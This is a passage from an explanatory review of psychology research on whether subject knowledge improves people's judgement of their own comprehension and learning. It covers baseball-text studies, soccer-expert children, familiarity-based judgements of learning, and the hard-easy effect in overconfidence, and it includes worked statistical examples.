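These figures, unlike the 1987 ratings, can show whether confidence rises faster than performance as people learn more. The two correlations, combined with the averages and standard deviations that Jee and colleagues report, give one straight line for predictions and another for scores. The table shows the predictions and scores that the lines imply for three levels of knowledge.

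| Baseball knowledge (out of 45) | Predicted correct answers | Actual correct answers | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| 15 (average) | 2.5 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

As knowledge increased, confidence rose slightly faster than performance, but it started so low that even the most knowledgeable students expected to do worse than they did. This does not support the claim that experts are overconfident. Griffin and colleagues also found in 2009 that readers were generally underconfident, and that those who knew more about baseball were less so.

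Knowledgeable readers also had better absolute accuracy. The correlation between knowledge and accuracy was .25 in the 2006 study, so knowledge accounted for about 6% of the variation. In the 2009 study, it accounted for 13% after statistical controls.

Higher scores alone can't explain why knowledgeable readers had smaller errors, because readers in the baseball experiment underestimated their scores on average. The errors shrank because predictions rose more with knowledge than scores did. This makes the result better evidence of a real advantage in self-assessment than it would have been if most readers had been overconfident.

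However, 13% is a small share. A client choosing between two people's estimates of their own understanding would have some reason to prefer the more knowledgeable person's estimate, but other differences between the two people would matter more.

### No clear effect on relative accuracy

Knowing more about baseball did not reliably help or harm readers' ability to tell which baseball texts they had understood better. In 2006, Jee and colleagues measured this ability, called relative accuracy, by correlating each student's five predictions with the five scores. The average correlation was .18 (or .20 as a gamma), a little below the .24 in the 2020 meta-analysis by Prinz and colleagues. Griffin and colleagues reported an average of only .13. In the 2006 study, the correlation between baseball knowledge and relative accuracy was −.076, which did not differ reliably from zero. Knowledge therefore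 accounted for about 0.6% of the variation (−.076 squared), not "less than 0.1%" as the paper states.

This estimate is too imprecise to show that knowledge makes no difference. If the students had assigned their predictions to the texts at random, their individual correlations would have scattered around zero with a standard deviation of .50, and the actual standard deviation was .53. Chance therefore probably explains most of the variation, though Jee and colleagues considered it an interesting open question why some people's accuracy was almost perfectly positive and others' almost perfectly negative.

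Across all 98 students, the reported correlation implies that average relative accuracy falls by about .13 as knowledge-test scores rise from 0 to 40. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about .45 to a rise of about .2. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, a small benefit, or a decline as large as the drop from .32 to .02 in the 1987 physics regression. They neither support nor refute the claim that knowledge harms relative accuracy.

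Jee and colleagues had to drop 13 students whose predictions did not vary enough to calculate a correlation. A student who predicts 5 for every baseball text because he knows the game, or 1 for every text because he doesn't, is a clear case of self-classification, but an analysis of relative accuracy can't include him. If more of the 13 came from one end of the knowledge scale than the other, excluding them would bias the comparison between fans and novices. Jee and colleagues don't report how much these students knew about baseball.

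In a 2007 study by de Bruin and colleagues, however, people with less topic knowledge had lower relative accuracy, according to *What Makes Learners Overestimate Their Text Comprehension?* (Golke, Steininger and Wittwer, 2022).

### Judging the subject or the text

Self-classification could also produce good absolute accuracy but poor relative accuracy, so these results alone can't show whether fans attended to what they had read.

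Griffin and colleagues tested whether knowledgeable people base their predictions on the subject alone by having a control group judge the same topics without reading the texts. If they do, reading should not change their predictions. Among the most knowledgeable quarter, predictions made without reading were slightly too high (a bias of +0.20) and predictions made after reading were too low (−0.38). Reading the texts seems to have made fans more cautious relative to how well they did.

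The comparison has two limits. First, the readers and non-readers were different people. Second, bias is the difference between a prediction and a score, so the shift of 0.58 questions could reflect a change in scores alone. The shift counts against self-classification only to the extent that reading changed the predictions.

Griffin and colleagues also asked people how familiar they were with the topics. Readers who felt more familiar with a topic were less underconfident about it, so familiarity did influence predictions, as Glenberg and his co-workers had argued. But the 1987 explanation also requires knowledgeable readers to rely on familiarity more than others do, at the expense of what they noticed in the text, and Griffin and colleagues found no sign of this. They concluded that knowledgeable readers used their familiarity with baseball more effectively to predict the level of their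 scores.

Self-classification may describe the novices better. In the table above, a student with no baseball knowledge expects 1.8 correct answers and gets 2.5. The texts were short and explained what they needed to, and at least one question on each was meant to be easy for novices. A student who thought "I don't know anything about baseball" and gave every text a low rating would have overlooked how much she had just learned from each text. A belief about one's own expertise predicts a test score better when much of that score comes from expertise, as it does for the fan.

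People can also hold such beliefs about the subject rather than about themselves. In *Physics is Harder than Psychology (Or Is It?)*, Zimmerman, Gerson and colleagues (2007) gave junior-high, high-school and college students short texts in several school subjects, with difficulty adjusted to each age group. In their first experiment, with 96 students, college students were overconfident about a psychology text and underconfident about texts on physics and chemistry. Junior-high and high-school students were fairly accurate on the science texts. College students showed a similar pattern in a second experiment, with 83 students and two texts per subject. One explanation Zimmerman and colleagues offer is that students learn over the years that physics is hard and psychology is easy, and then judge their comprehension by the subject's reputation.

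Zimmerman and colleagues didn't measure how much each student knew about each subject, so their results don't show how knowledge affects these judgements. The results do show that more schooling doesn't automatically improve the judgements. However, an earlier study they cite, by Brubaker-Ward (1995), found that graduate students judged better than undergraduates, and both judged better than high-school students. The first experiment also needs careful interpretation because the researchers standardised confidence ratings and test scores to put them on a common scale. A zero on that scale means that confidence was as high, relative to the average, as performance, not that a student predicted the right score. In the second experiment, students also predicted how many questions they would get right, and this more direct measure gave broadly similar results.

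### Three reasons why knowledge might help

There are several ways in which knowing a subject could improve a reader's judgement, and they don't all predict the same results.

One explanation is that knowledge gives readers a standard for full understanding. To notice that you don't understand why a curve ball curves, you need some idea of what an explanation would have to include. Someone who has never thought about it may be satisfied with "because the pitcher spins it", while someone who knows more sees that this leaves out what the spin does to the air. A reader with a better standard should predict more accurately how many questions they can answer, which fits the baseball studies' results for absolute accuracy. The explanation doesn't fit the direction of the errors, though, because a lower standard should normally make novices overconfident, and the baseball novices were the most underconfident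 readers in the sample.

A second possibility is that knowledge frees up attention. Readers have to work out what a text means before they can check whether they have understood it, and both tasks use working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. As Golke and colleagues explain, someone who struggles with the first task has less capacity left for the second. A fan who already knows what a bunt is has more capacity left to notice that the argument about bunting didn't quite make sense. Experiments by Griffin and others in 2008 support part of this account. Readers with less working memory had lower relative accuracy after reading a text once, and rereading removed the disadvantage.

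If knowledge frees working memory, fans should have had better relative accuracy than novices on the baseball texts, but there is no sign that they did. However, students in the 2006 study read at their own pace and could reread a text before moving on, so novices might have made up for the extra work by taking more time. A fairer test would let everyone read each text only once.

The third account concerns what readers base their judgements on. Golke and colleagues use a framework proposed by the psychologist Asher Koriat in 1997, in which people can't observe their own understanding and have to infer it from cues. Some cues come from processing the text, such as how well its parts fit together in the reader's mind or how easily the reader could explain it to someone else. Others are available without reading the text, such as a reader's belief that they are good at physics. Cues from processing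 the text are usually more valid. Knowledge should make them more informative, because a reader with a richer mental model of the text has more to inspect. But knowledge also strengthens the reader's general impression of knowing the subject, which is the cue that self-classification relies on.

On this account the two effects work against each other, so relative accuracy could rise, fall or stay the same depending on which cues a reader uses. This makes the account hard to test with relative accuracy alone. The control group gives it some support, since fans' predictions apparently depended partly on the texts. Overall, the baseball data support the claim that knowledgeable readers have a better idea of how well they will do in general, but don't show that they are better at noticing what they missed in a particular text.

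### Child soccer experts

An earlier study of children provides evidence that knowledge helps readers notice problems. In *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989) reported two experiments with third, fifth and seventh graders from the Heidelberg area of Germany. They classified children who answered at least 8 of 13 questions about soccer correctly as soccer experts. The experts averaged about 10 correct answers and the novices between 5 and 6.

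In the first experiment, 576 children listened twice to a story, following along in a written version, about a young player in an important match. The researchers had planted contradictions in it, such as describing the hero first as fast and later as slow. About 15 minutes afterwards, the children answered questions, including three that tested whether they had noticed a contradiction.

At every age, the experts noticed more contradictions than the novices. Among seventh graders with high verbal ability, experts noticed an average of 1.50 of the three contradictions and novices noticed 0.88. Third graders noticed very few, with experts averaging 0.22 to 0.29 and novices 0.07. Verbal ability made a difference only in the oldest group.

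This result counts against the worry, raised by the 1982 experiments, that experts miss more contradictions because fewer unfamiliar terms interrupt their reading. Soccer knowledge also can't fully explain the result, because some contradictions, such as a fast player being described as slow, didn't require it. The result fits the idea that experts had attention to spare, although they may also have been more interested in the story.

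Even so, the oldest and most able experts missed half the contradictions. The researchers did not ask the children how confident they were, so we don't know whether experts who missed a contradiction were less sure of their understanding than novices who missed one.

The second experiment, with 185 children, did include self-assessments. The children read the same story, predicted how many of its sentences they could recall, and then recalled as much as they could. In a separate test they filled in 20 blanks in the story and said whether they thought each answer was right. Experts and novices differed reliably on every measure except a recognition test and a questionnaire about memory, so the experts had an advantage in both kinds of self-assessment.

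But the way Schneider and colleagues scored both tasks favours children who remember more. For the predictions, they divided the size of the error by the amount recalled:

prediction error = |predicted recall − actual recall| / actual recall

Suppose two children both predict 12, but one recalls 18 and the other recalls 6. Both are wrong by 6, but the first gets a score of 0.33 and the second a score of 1.00, where lower is better. For the blanks, the researchers counted the correct judgements. If two children say "right" every time without assessing their answers, the one who fills in 15 blanks correctly scores 15 and the one who fills in 8 correctly scores 8.

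The experts recalled more and filled in more blanks correctly, so they would probably have looked better on both measures even if they had no more insight into their own memory than the novices. The contradictions are stronger evidence, because the children had to notice something wrong in the text itself. Both experiments tested memory for a simple story, and a specialist reading a technical argument faces a harder task.

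### Actual knowledge and believed knowledge

Readers in the baseball studies were underconfident, which is unusual because most readers in most studies overestimate their comprehension. This limits how far we can generalise from the results. Golke and colleagues suspect that the materials caused the underconfidence, since the texts and tests involved detailed baseball knowledge and most of the readers were psychology students who knew little about the game.

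The difficulty of the texts may also have mattered. Golke and Wittwer (2017), in *High-Performing Readers Underestimate Their Text Comprehension*, gave 105 university students an easy and a hard text, which differed in how explicitly their sentences were connected. Students underestimated their comprehension of the easy text and overestimated it for the hard one, though skilled readers were less prone to overestimate. If short, self-contained baseball texts count as easy, underconfidence is the normal result, and harder texts might have made both fans and novices overconfident.

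Golke and colleagues studied readers who did overestimate their comprehension. In the 2022 study, 255 university students from various courses read three difficult texts of about 600 words on theories in psychology and education. Before reading, they rated their knowledge of the three topics and took a 12-question test of it. For each text, they then predicted how many of six factual questions and six inference questions they would get right. The researchers also measured reading skill, working memory, reasoning, personality and several of the students' beliefs about themselves, to estimate the contribution of each with the others held constant.

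On the factual questions, students overestimated their scores more if they knew less about the topic, and also if they believed they knew more. The effect of actual knowledge became statistically reliable only once the researchers took believed knowledge into account. This is presumably because the two tend to go together and their opposite effects partly cancel out, so a study that measured only one of them could easily have found no effect.

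This suggests a more precise version of self-classification. Thinking of oneself as knowledgeable seems to inflate confidence, and actual knowledge seems to offset this by raising performance. Experts normally have both, so whether they are overconfident would depend on how well their opinion of their knowledge matches what they actually know. That match may differ a good deal between a working specialist and someone who took a few courses years ago.

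In this study, actual knowledge reduced bias mainly by raising scores. Students who knew more did considerably better on the factual questions but predicted only slightly higher scores. Since most students overestimated, this was enough to reduce their bias, whether or not they had monitored their reading any better. For the baseball fans' bias to shrink, however, their predictions had to rise by more than their scores. Knowledge reduced bias in both cases, but only the baseball result suggests better judgement.

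Actual knowledge had no reliable effect on bias for the inference questions, which are closer to what most people mean by understanding. This could be because knowledge doesn't help there, or because the inference questions barely measured a common ability. Their internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to different questions are related, was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Knowledge also didn't reduce bias in judgements that students made after answering. That agrees with the 1987 finding that the accuracy of such judgements didn't depend on how many courses people had taken. Once students have seen the questions, those who know little can apparently tell that they did badly.

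Together, the characteristics that reliably predicted bias explained 17% of the variation for factual predictions and 14% for inference predictions. Topic knowledge was only one of these characteristics, so it can't have been a major cause of overconfidence by itself. The range of topic knowledge was also narrow, since the topics were new or nearly new to many of the students. Golke and colleagues speculate that knowing one has no background in a topic may do less harm than believing one has a little.

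Gaining a little knowledge doesn't have to make people overconfident. In the experiments reported in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, people read about 1,100 words on natural selection, and their confidence in their understanding rose in line with what they had learned. Telling them before they read how they had done on a test of the topic improved the match between confidence and knowledge, but warning them that the topic was complex did not change their confidence. One would expect this if people bring a general opinion of their own knowledge to their reading, because a test result can correct that opinion, while a general warning gives them nothing specific to correct it with. These results apply to beginners, however, since the researchers excluded people from the first experiment if their college major suggested expertise in natural selection.

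### From baseball fans to professionals

Few of the people in the baseball studies were experts by any ordinary standard. In the 2006 study, the average score on the knowledge test was 15 out of 45. Of the 98 students, 34 scored 5 or less, only 17 scored above 30, and one scored above 40. The correlations mostly reflect differences between people who know almost nothing about baseball and people who know a fair amount.

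Understanding the texts also took more than knowledge of the game. Why a curve ball curves and what the crack of the bat reveals are partly questions of physics, and the questionnaire included a question about how many physics courses students had taken. A fan who knew every rule might have no advantage in judging whether he had followed the physics. Professionals' expertise is usually closer to the content of what they read, so their advantage in absolute accuracy might be larger than the fans' was.

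On the other hand, professionals have stronger reasons to classify themselves as experts. A cardiologist has a title, a salary and colleagues who defer to her on questions about the heart. A student who knows a lot about baseball has none of this, and nothing in the experiment made him feel that he ought to understand the text. If self-classification depends on how closely a person's identity is tied to a subject, college fans are a poor group to study. Baseball is a clean test of knowledge because knowing the game doesn't depend on intelligence or schooling, but this independence also removes much of what distinguishes professionals from everyone else.

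The fans also read short explanations written for people who might know nothing about the game, and misunderstanding them had no consequences. A specialist reads long documents that assume a great deal of knowledge and often omit steps, and both the general level of confidence and the direction of the errors could change with texts like those. We therefore can't predict how accurate a specialist will be from a fan's advantage of a few tenths of a question on a five-question test, but that advantage is a reason to doubt that knowledge by itself makes readers overconfident. The results for the fans and the physics students give no reason to expect that expertise is enough for the harder task of identifying which document one has misunderstood.

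## Learning new facts in familiar subjects

A reader who predicts a score for a 400-word text has to combine many impressions into one number. Some psychologists use a simpler task, in which people study separate facts and give a judgement of learning for each one, which is their estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the chance that they will be able to answer a question about it later. A student might read that karyokinesis is the division of the nucleus during the cell cycle, enter 60%, and later have to type "karyokinesis" in answer to a question.

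The task avoids several problems with the reading experiments. The judgement and the question concern the same fact, typed answers are hard to guess, and judgements and scores are both percentages, so researchers can calculate bias. However, the test measures memory. A student can recall "karyokinesis" without understanding cell division, whereas a specialist reading a report has to follow an argument. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about comprehension. They show how knowing a subject affects people's confidence about new material in it.

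### Ten subjects in order of knowledge

Shanks and Serra (2014), in *Domain familiarity as a cue for judgments of learning*, asked people to rank ten university subjects, including biology, business, history and sociology, from best known to least known. The participants then studied ten textbook facts from each subject, judged how well they had learned each fact as they went, and took a test on all 100. A follow-up paper, *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (Serra and Shanks, 2023), summarises these results. People recalled more facts from the subjects they knew better, but their judgements rose more steeply with familiarity than their recall did. They were overconfident in general, and most overconfident about the subjects they knew best.

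Serra and Shanks call this pattern the overutilization, or overuse, of domain familiarity, the general sense of knowing a subject. Relying on familiarity is sensible up to a point. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that people who already knew more about cooking or American football remembered more new information about it, which they called a "rich-get-richer" effect. The Learning Scientists' *Prior Knowledge and Retrieval Practice* (2022) points out that Witherby and Carpenter measured people's knowledge rather than manipulating it, so something else about the cooks and football fans could have helped them. Familiarity predicts learning either way, so students who ignored it would lose useful information. They overuse it when their judgements differ more between subjects than their scores do.

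People underuse some cues when judging their own learning. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) had participants learn word pairs and found that repeating a pair or showing it for longer affected recall more than it affected their judgements. In the 2014 experiments, familiarity with a subject affected judgements more than recall, which suggests that people give more weight to what they think they know than to how they studied.

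The published statistics allow a rough estimate of the size of the overuse. In the first study of the follow-up, if the trends were close to straight lines, recall rose by about 17 percentage points from the least-known to the best-known subject and judgements rose by about 27, so overconfidence grew by about 10 points. Across the whole follow-up, recall averaged around 25% and judgements around 50%, so students were overconfident by about 25 points on average, and most of that error was unrelated to their familiarity with the subject.

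The ranking is also a limited measure of expertise. It records what students believe about their knowledge, and it compares each student's subjects only with one another, so a first-year student's best-known subject might be one she took for a single term.

### When people rely too much on familiarity

In the follow-up, Serra and Shanks changed one part of the procedure at a time to find out what causes the overuse. Each of the first three studies had 100 students at Texas Tech University, divided into two groups of 50. The table shows how strongly overconfidence rose with familiarity in each group. This trend is measured by partial eta squared, which here runs from 0, when the students' individual trends average to zero, to 1, when every student has the same trend.

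| Study | Group | Subjects ranked | Order of the facts | Trend in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No warning | Before studying | Grouped by subject | .162 |
| 1 | Warning | Before studying | Grouped by subject | .154 |
| 2 | Ranking first | Before studying | Grouped by subject | .313 |
| 2 | Ranking last | After the test | Grouped by subject | .013 |
| 3 | Grouped | Before studying | Grouped by subject | .299 |
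| 3 | Mixed | Before studying | Random | .001 |

In the first study, just before they began, half the students read a warning that people tend to judge each fact by how much they know about the topic in general. They were asked to concentrate on the single fact instead. The warning made no detectable difference to the students' judgements, their recall or the trend in overconfidence. Serra and Shanks take this as some evidence that students weren't deliberately applying a belief such as "I'm good at biology". But the students took part online for course credit, and some may have skimmed the warning or forgotten it by the fortieth fact. Others may have tried to follow it but had no better basis for their judgements.

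The second study tested whether ranking the subjects makes people think about familiarity. Half the students ranked them at the start and half did so after the test. Serra and Shanks conclude that this order made no difference, because it did not interact significantly with the trend (*p* = .187). Their data are less clear, because that test covers any difference in shape across the ten ranks and is not very sensitive to a difference in slope. When they compared the two slopes directly, the slopes differed (*p* = .040), and only the students who ranked the subjects at the start showed the overuse.

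The weaker trend among students who did the ranking last may have another cause. A student who had just left most of the chemistry questions blank might have moved chemistry down her list. The ranking would then follow recall more closely, which would make the judgements look less exaggerated even if they had not changed.

The third study gave the clearest result. When students saw the 100 facts in random order, they still gave higher judgements to facts from better-known subjects, but overconfidence no longer rose with familiarity. Students who saw the facts grouped by subject had similar average recall and judgements. Grouping therefore widened the gap between students' judgements for their strong and weak subjects without making them more confident overall.

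This result also rules out a purely statistical explanation. Because recall can't fall below zero, the hard questions could have narrowed the differences in recall between subjects without narrowing the differences in confidence. But the questions were equally hard for the students who saw them in random order, and their confidence didn't exceed their recall. Regression to the mean, another common explanation, would produce the most overconfidence in the least-known subjects, which is the opposite of what happened.

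Serra and Shanks offer several explanations for the effect of grouping. Ten biology facts in a row may make biology seem relevant to the judgement. This would fit Mueller and Dunlosky's theory that people who are unsure what to base a judgement on look for cues in the task. In one of Mueller and Dunlosky's experiments, people led to expect that the colour of the type would affect their memory started to use colour in their judgements, although it made no difference to what they remembered. Alternatively, related facts may feel easier to take in when they come one after another. Grouping may also change only how people translate their confidence into a percentage, and not the confidence itself.

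In the fourth study, 160 students each ranked the subjects and then studied 20 facts from just one, either their first, fourth, seventh or tenth best-known. Recall and judgements again rose with familiarity, but overconfidence was about the same in all four groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the study compared different people. Based on the reported variation, the difference in overconfidence between the best-known and least-known subjects has a margin of error of about ±10 points, which is as large as the effect in the first study.

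Overuse therefore appeared only in the groups that both ranked the subjects beforehand and studied several of them one at a time. Serra and Shanks accept that overuse may be very rare outside such conditions. They give the example of a student revising for several final exams, who may stop too early on the subject in which she could have earned her best mark. A patent lawyer who reads a file in her own speciality and then one in another field is in a similar position. A cardiologist who reads about hearts all day is closer to the students in the fourth study, who showed no sign of overuse.

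### Invented facts about football and cooking

Experts may already know textbook facts, which makes it hard to use those facts to study how experts learn. Witherby, Carpenter and Smith (2023) used invented facts instead in *Exploring the relationship between prior knowledge and metacognitive monitoring accuracy*. In four experiments, students took tests of their knowledge of football and cooking, learned invented facts about those subjects, and then answered questions about them. The invented facts included that a "claster" is a type of kitchen knife and that the Super Bowl trophy costs $65,000.

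Students who knew more about a subject had lower relative accuracy in their judgements of learning. In two of the experiments, students also rated their confidence in each answer after giving it, and the accuracy of those ratings was unrelated to their knowledge. Similarly, the physics students of 1987 made less accurate predictions the more courses they had taken, but their postdictions did not get worse.

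Part of the new evidence fits Glenberg and Epstein's explanation, self-classification. In their discussion of the study, Hu and colleagues report that the lowest judgements of students with high knowledge were sometimes 50 or even 80 on the 100-point scale, while students with low knowledge went down to 0. A football fan who starts by assuming they will remember most of the facts can use only the top of the scale to distinguish between them.

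But Witherby and colleagues found that accuracy was lower because students with high knowledge remembered more of the facts they had expected to forget. The same thing happened in the fourth experiment, in which students simply predicted whether or not they would remember each fact.

An invented example shows how this lowers gamma. A novice and an expert each study 20 facts and expect to remember ten of them.

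| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, of the 10 they expected to remember | 5 | 8 |
| Recalled, of the 10 they expected to forget | 1 | 5 |
| Bias (number expected minus number recalled) | +4 | −3 |
| Gamma | .80 | .60 |

The novice has 5 × 9 = 45 usable pairs in the right order and 1 × 5 = 5 in the wrong order, so *G* = 40/50. The expert has 8 × 5 = 40 in the right order and 5 × 2 = 10 in the wrong order, so *G* = 30/50.

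The expert has the lower gamma, but someone who has to rely on one of the two should probably still choose her. When she expects to remember a fact, she is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the novice. Most of her errors involve facts she expected to forget but remembered, which would probably lead to some unnecessary revision. A low gamma would be much more worrying if it came from facts she was sure of and got wrong. Both kinds of error lower gamma in the same way, so the finding that knowledge lowers relative accuracy doesn't by itself mean that experts overlook what they have failed to learn.

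The invented facts may have contributed to the result. Two of them were that goulash is the national dish of Turkey and that confit is a way of searing meat quickly. Anyone who cooks a lot knows that goulash is Hungarian and that confit is cooked slowly. They might expect to forget a statement that sounds false, then remember it because it was wrong. If so, some of the surprising memories came from a conflict with existing knowledge, and such conflicts are rare when people learn true facts about their own subject.

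### Missing gammas in the ten-subject studies

In the football and cooking experiments, relative accuracy fell as knowledge increased. Shanks and Serra had reported in 2014 that it didn't change with familiarity. However, Witherby and colleagues noticed that only 10 of the 50 people in the first 2014 experiment had a gamma, the measure of relative accuracy, for all ten subjects. The statistical test drops anyone with a missing value, so that experiment's result was based on a fifth of the participants.

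Serra and Shanks reanalysed the experiment and entered a zero wherever gamma was missing, which let them keep all 50 people. They reason that a zero conveys the same information as a missing value, since in both cases judgements are unrelated to recall. Relative accuracy now rose with familiarity (*p* = .008 for a linear trend).

A gamma of zero is reasonable for a student who gave all ten facts in a subject the same judgement, because the student drew no distinctions, but not for a student who recalled none of the ten. Her judgements might have been excellent or useless, and the test can't show which if she got every answer wrong. Recall was low in these experiments and lowest in the least-known subjects, so students probably recalled nothing most often there. Average gamma was above zero, so each added zero lowered the average. The zeros would therefore have lowered it most in the least-known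 subjects, and could have produced a rising trend by themselves.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that students' true gamma is .40 in every subject, and that 5% of values are missing in the best-known subject and 25% in the least-known, with the others in between. If values go missing independently, about one student in five has all ten, as in the experiment. Replacing the missing values with zeros lowers the average gamma to .38 in the best-known subject and .30 in the least-known, a difference of .08. The published figures imply that the trend in the reanalysis was a difference of at most about .20. The zeros could therefore have created a substantial part of the trend, but to explain all of a .20 difference, the share of missing values would have to differ by 50 percentage points between the two subjects.

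The rest of the trend in the reanalysis may have been due to chance. In the four follow-up studies, Serra and Shanks entered zeros in the same way and found no relation between familiarity and relative accuracy in any group. They conclude that the trend may have been spurious.

However, if zeros lower the average in the least-known subjects, the flat line in these later results, with zeros included, could conceal a small decline in relative accuracy as familiarity rises. The fourth study is least affected, since each student had 20 facts from one subject and so was more likely to recall at least one. Its margin of error for the difference in gamma between the best-known and least-known subjects is about .17, so it would very probably have detected a decline as steep as the drop from .32 to .02 in the 1987 regression, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

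The facts themselves may also explain why the two sets of experiments disagree. A biology student who already knows the word "karyokinesis" gives that fact a judgement of 100% and answers correctly, which raises his gamma for biology even though he has not judged any new learning. Students would have met more such facts in their best-known subjects, which could have hidden a real decline there. Invented facts remove this advantage. The two sets also make different comparisons. Most of the ten-subject studies compare each student's strong subjects with the same student's weak ones, while the football and cooking experiments compare people who know a lot with people who know little, and those people could also differ in how well they learn in general.

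### Good learners and poor monitoring

Learning ability, as distinct from knowledge of a subject, has a weak negative correlation with relative accuracy. The meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues combined 43 effects from 13 studies, in which a total of 2,406 people learned word pairs, word lists or images. The average correlation between how much people recalled and their gamma was −.10 (95% confidence interval −.15 to −.05), and 31 of the 43 effects were negative.

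The title of their paper calls good learners "poor monitors", but a correlation of −.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in monitoring. Two new experiments found stronger correlations. In one, 102 students in China studied paintings and, in a separate task, Swahili words with their Chinese translations. Those who remembered the paintings better were worse at predicting which Swahili words they would recall (−.23). Learning and monitoring were measured in different tasks, so this result can't be due to using the same answers for both. The other, a preregistered experiment with 481 people, used only the Swahili words and found a correlation of −.27.

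Hu and colleagues call their explanation "expert underconfidence", a name that is easy to misunderstand because their experts are people who learn quickly. None of the participants in the two new experiments had studied Swahili before, so the results concern learning ability and are not direct evidence about people who already know a subject, such as physicists or cooks.

As in the football and cooking experiments, the proposed mechanism is that better performers remember many items they had expected to forget. Hu and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship runs through an intermediate variable. Good learners' recall of low-rated items lowered their relative accuracy, and their recall of high-rated items raised it by a smaller amount. But gamma, the measure of relative accuracy, is calculated from both kinds of recall, so they were bound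 to be related to it. The analysis therefore shows where good learners lose accuracy but can't explain why they underrate the harder items.

They did rule out one other cause, that good learners gave everything a high judgement, which would leave little variation and lower gamma. In the 43 datasets, people who recalled more used about as much of the scale as everyone else (a correlation of −.04). By contrast, some knowledgeable students in the football and cooking experiments used a narrow range, which suggests that subject knowledge may affect judgements in a way that general ability doesn't.

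In the same data, how accurately the best learners judged their own recall depends on the measure. In the experiment with 481 people, the quarter with the lowest recall overestimated their scores by 32 percentage points on average, and the quarter with the highest recall underestimated theirs by 13. The best learners' estimates were much closer to their actual scores, but they were worse at saying which words they would recall.

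### Overconfident students and underconfident fans

As knowledge increased, confidence rose faster than performance, both for the students who ranked ten subjects and for the readers in the baseball studies. The students were most overconfident about the subjects they knew best. The readers were underconfident, but the most knowledgeable were the least underconfident.

When knowledge of a subject makes people more confident, their predicted scores move closer to their actual scores if they were underconfident, and further away if they were overconfident. Knowledge can therefore appear to help or harm absolute accuracy depending on whether the task makes everybody under- or overconfident.

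Difficulty is the most obvious reason the levels differed. Baseball readers answered about 62% of the questions correctly, while the students recalled about 25% of their facts. Golke and Wittwer found the same pattern with easy and hard texts. The timing of the test could also matter. The students judged each fact while it was fresh, when it is hard to imagine forgetting it, and then studied up to 99 others before the test. The baseball readers faced the questions after only five texts, and they knew from a practice text what kind of questions to expect.

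If difficulty is the explanation, and if confidence keeps rising faster than performance, then harder texts should make knowledgeable readers the most overconfident. A 2022 study by Golke and colleagues comes closest to testing this. It found that overconfidence on factual questions rose with believed knowledge but fell with actual knowledge. The Texas students' ranking of ten subjects measured believed knowledge, while the 45-item baseball test measured actual knowledge. The Texas students' overconfidence may therefore reflect how much they thought they knew more than how much they did know.

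## How confident experts are in right and wrong answers

Students who rank their own subjects can be mistaken about which ones they know. A degree or job in a field is firmer evidence of knowledge, and psychologists have tested people with these qualifications. Participants usually answer a question and then say how sure they are that the answer is right. Specialists make the same kind of judgement when people consult them, normally giving an opinion with some sign of how firmly they hold it.

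Judging an answer after giving it should be easier than predicting performance beforehand. In the 1987 experiment, judgements made after answering were much more accurate than predictions, and they were no less accurate among students who had taken more physics. But gamma doesn't measure how sure people were of their wrong answers, which are the ones that cause trouble for anyone who relies on them.

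### The hard-easy effect

Most people are too sure of their answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summarised the typical results of the time. When people called an answer 70% likely to be right, they were right about 60% of the time, and when they said 90%, they were right about 75% of the time. When they were absolutely certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they trusted this certainty enough to bet money on it.

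In their 1977 paper *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know more are somewhat better at judging how much they know. Most people were overconfident, and those who did worst were the most overconfident. People who knew more were also more confident, as they should be. But confidence matched performance best when people got about 80% of the questions right, and in general people seemed rather insensitive to how much they knew.

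Insensitivity here means that confidence changes too little when accuracy changes. This produces the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grows as questions get harder. Suppose a person's average confidence, in percent, follows this invented rule:

confidence = 40 + (0.5 × percentage of correct answers)

Someone who follows the rule has no bias at 80% correct. If the questions get harder and her score falls to 60%, her confidence falls only to 70%, so she is overconfident by 10 points. In the table below, the novice and Expert A both follow the rule. Expert B's confidence is always 5 points above the rule.

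| | Correct answers | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, ordinary quiz | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Expert A, ordinary quiz | 90% | 85% | −5 |
| Expert A, harder quiz | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Expert B, ordinary quiz | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Expert B, harder quiz | 60% | 75% | +15 |

Expert A has no more insight into her own knowledge than the novice, and seems to have more on the ordinary quiz only because she finds the questions easier. Expert B also seems to judge his knowledge better than the novice on that quiz, where he is less overconfident, but he would be more overconfident than the novice on a quiz that both found equally hard. Comparing experts and novices on the same questions therefore can't show which group judges its own knowledge better. The same problem affects another of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results, that training people in an unfamiliar task improved both their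 accuracy and their calibration. Higher accuracy alone would improve calibration somewhat.

The effect arises partly because people can't tell exactly how hard a question is, so their confidence stays closer to its usual level than it should. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, report that people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. They also found the opposite pattern when people compare themselves with others, so someone can underestimate her score on an easy task and still wrongly believe that she did better than everyone else. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because nobody should be less than 50% confident in a true/false answer, but trick questions can push accuracy below 50%. Any group that faces enough of them will look overconfident.

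Warning people that a task is hard doesn't seem to cure their overconfidence. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, ran eight experiments on people's confidence in various judgements and found almost uniform overconfidence, even among people who had been warned. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, noted that few remedies had worked. Those that had seemed to direct people's answers without giving them a better sense of how much they knew.

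The effect matters for specialists because people consult them most on questions that even they find hard. An accountant who answers routine tax questions all year may be well calibrated on those questions. If she is like Expert A, she'll be overconfident about the unusual case that a client pays her to look at, and neither of them will be able to tell from her good record on routine ones.

### Experts in climate science, statistics and investment

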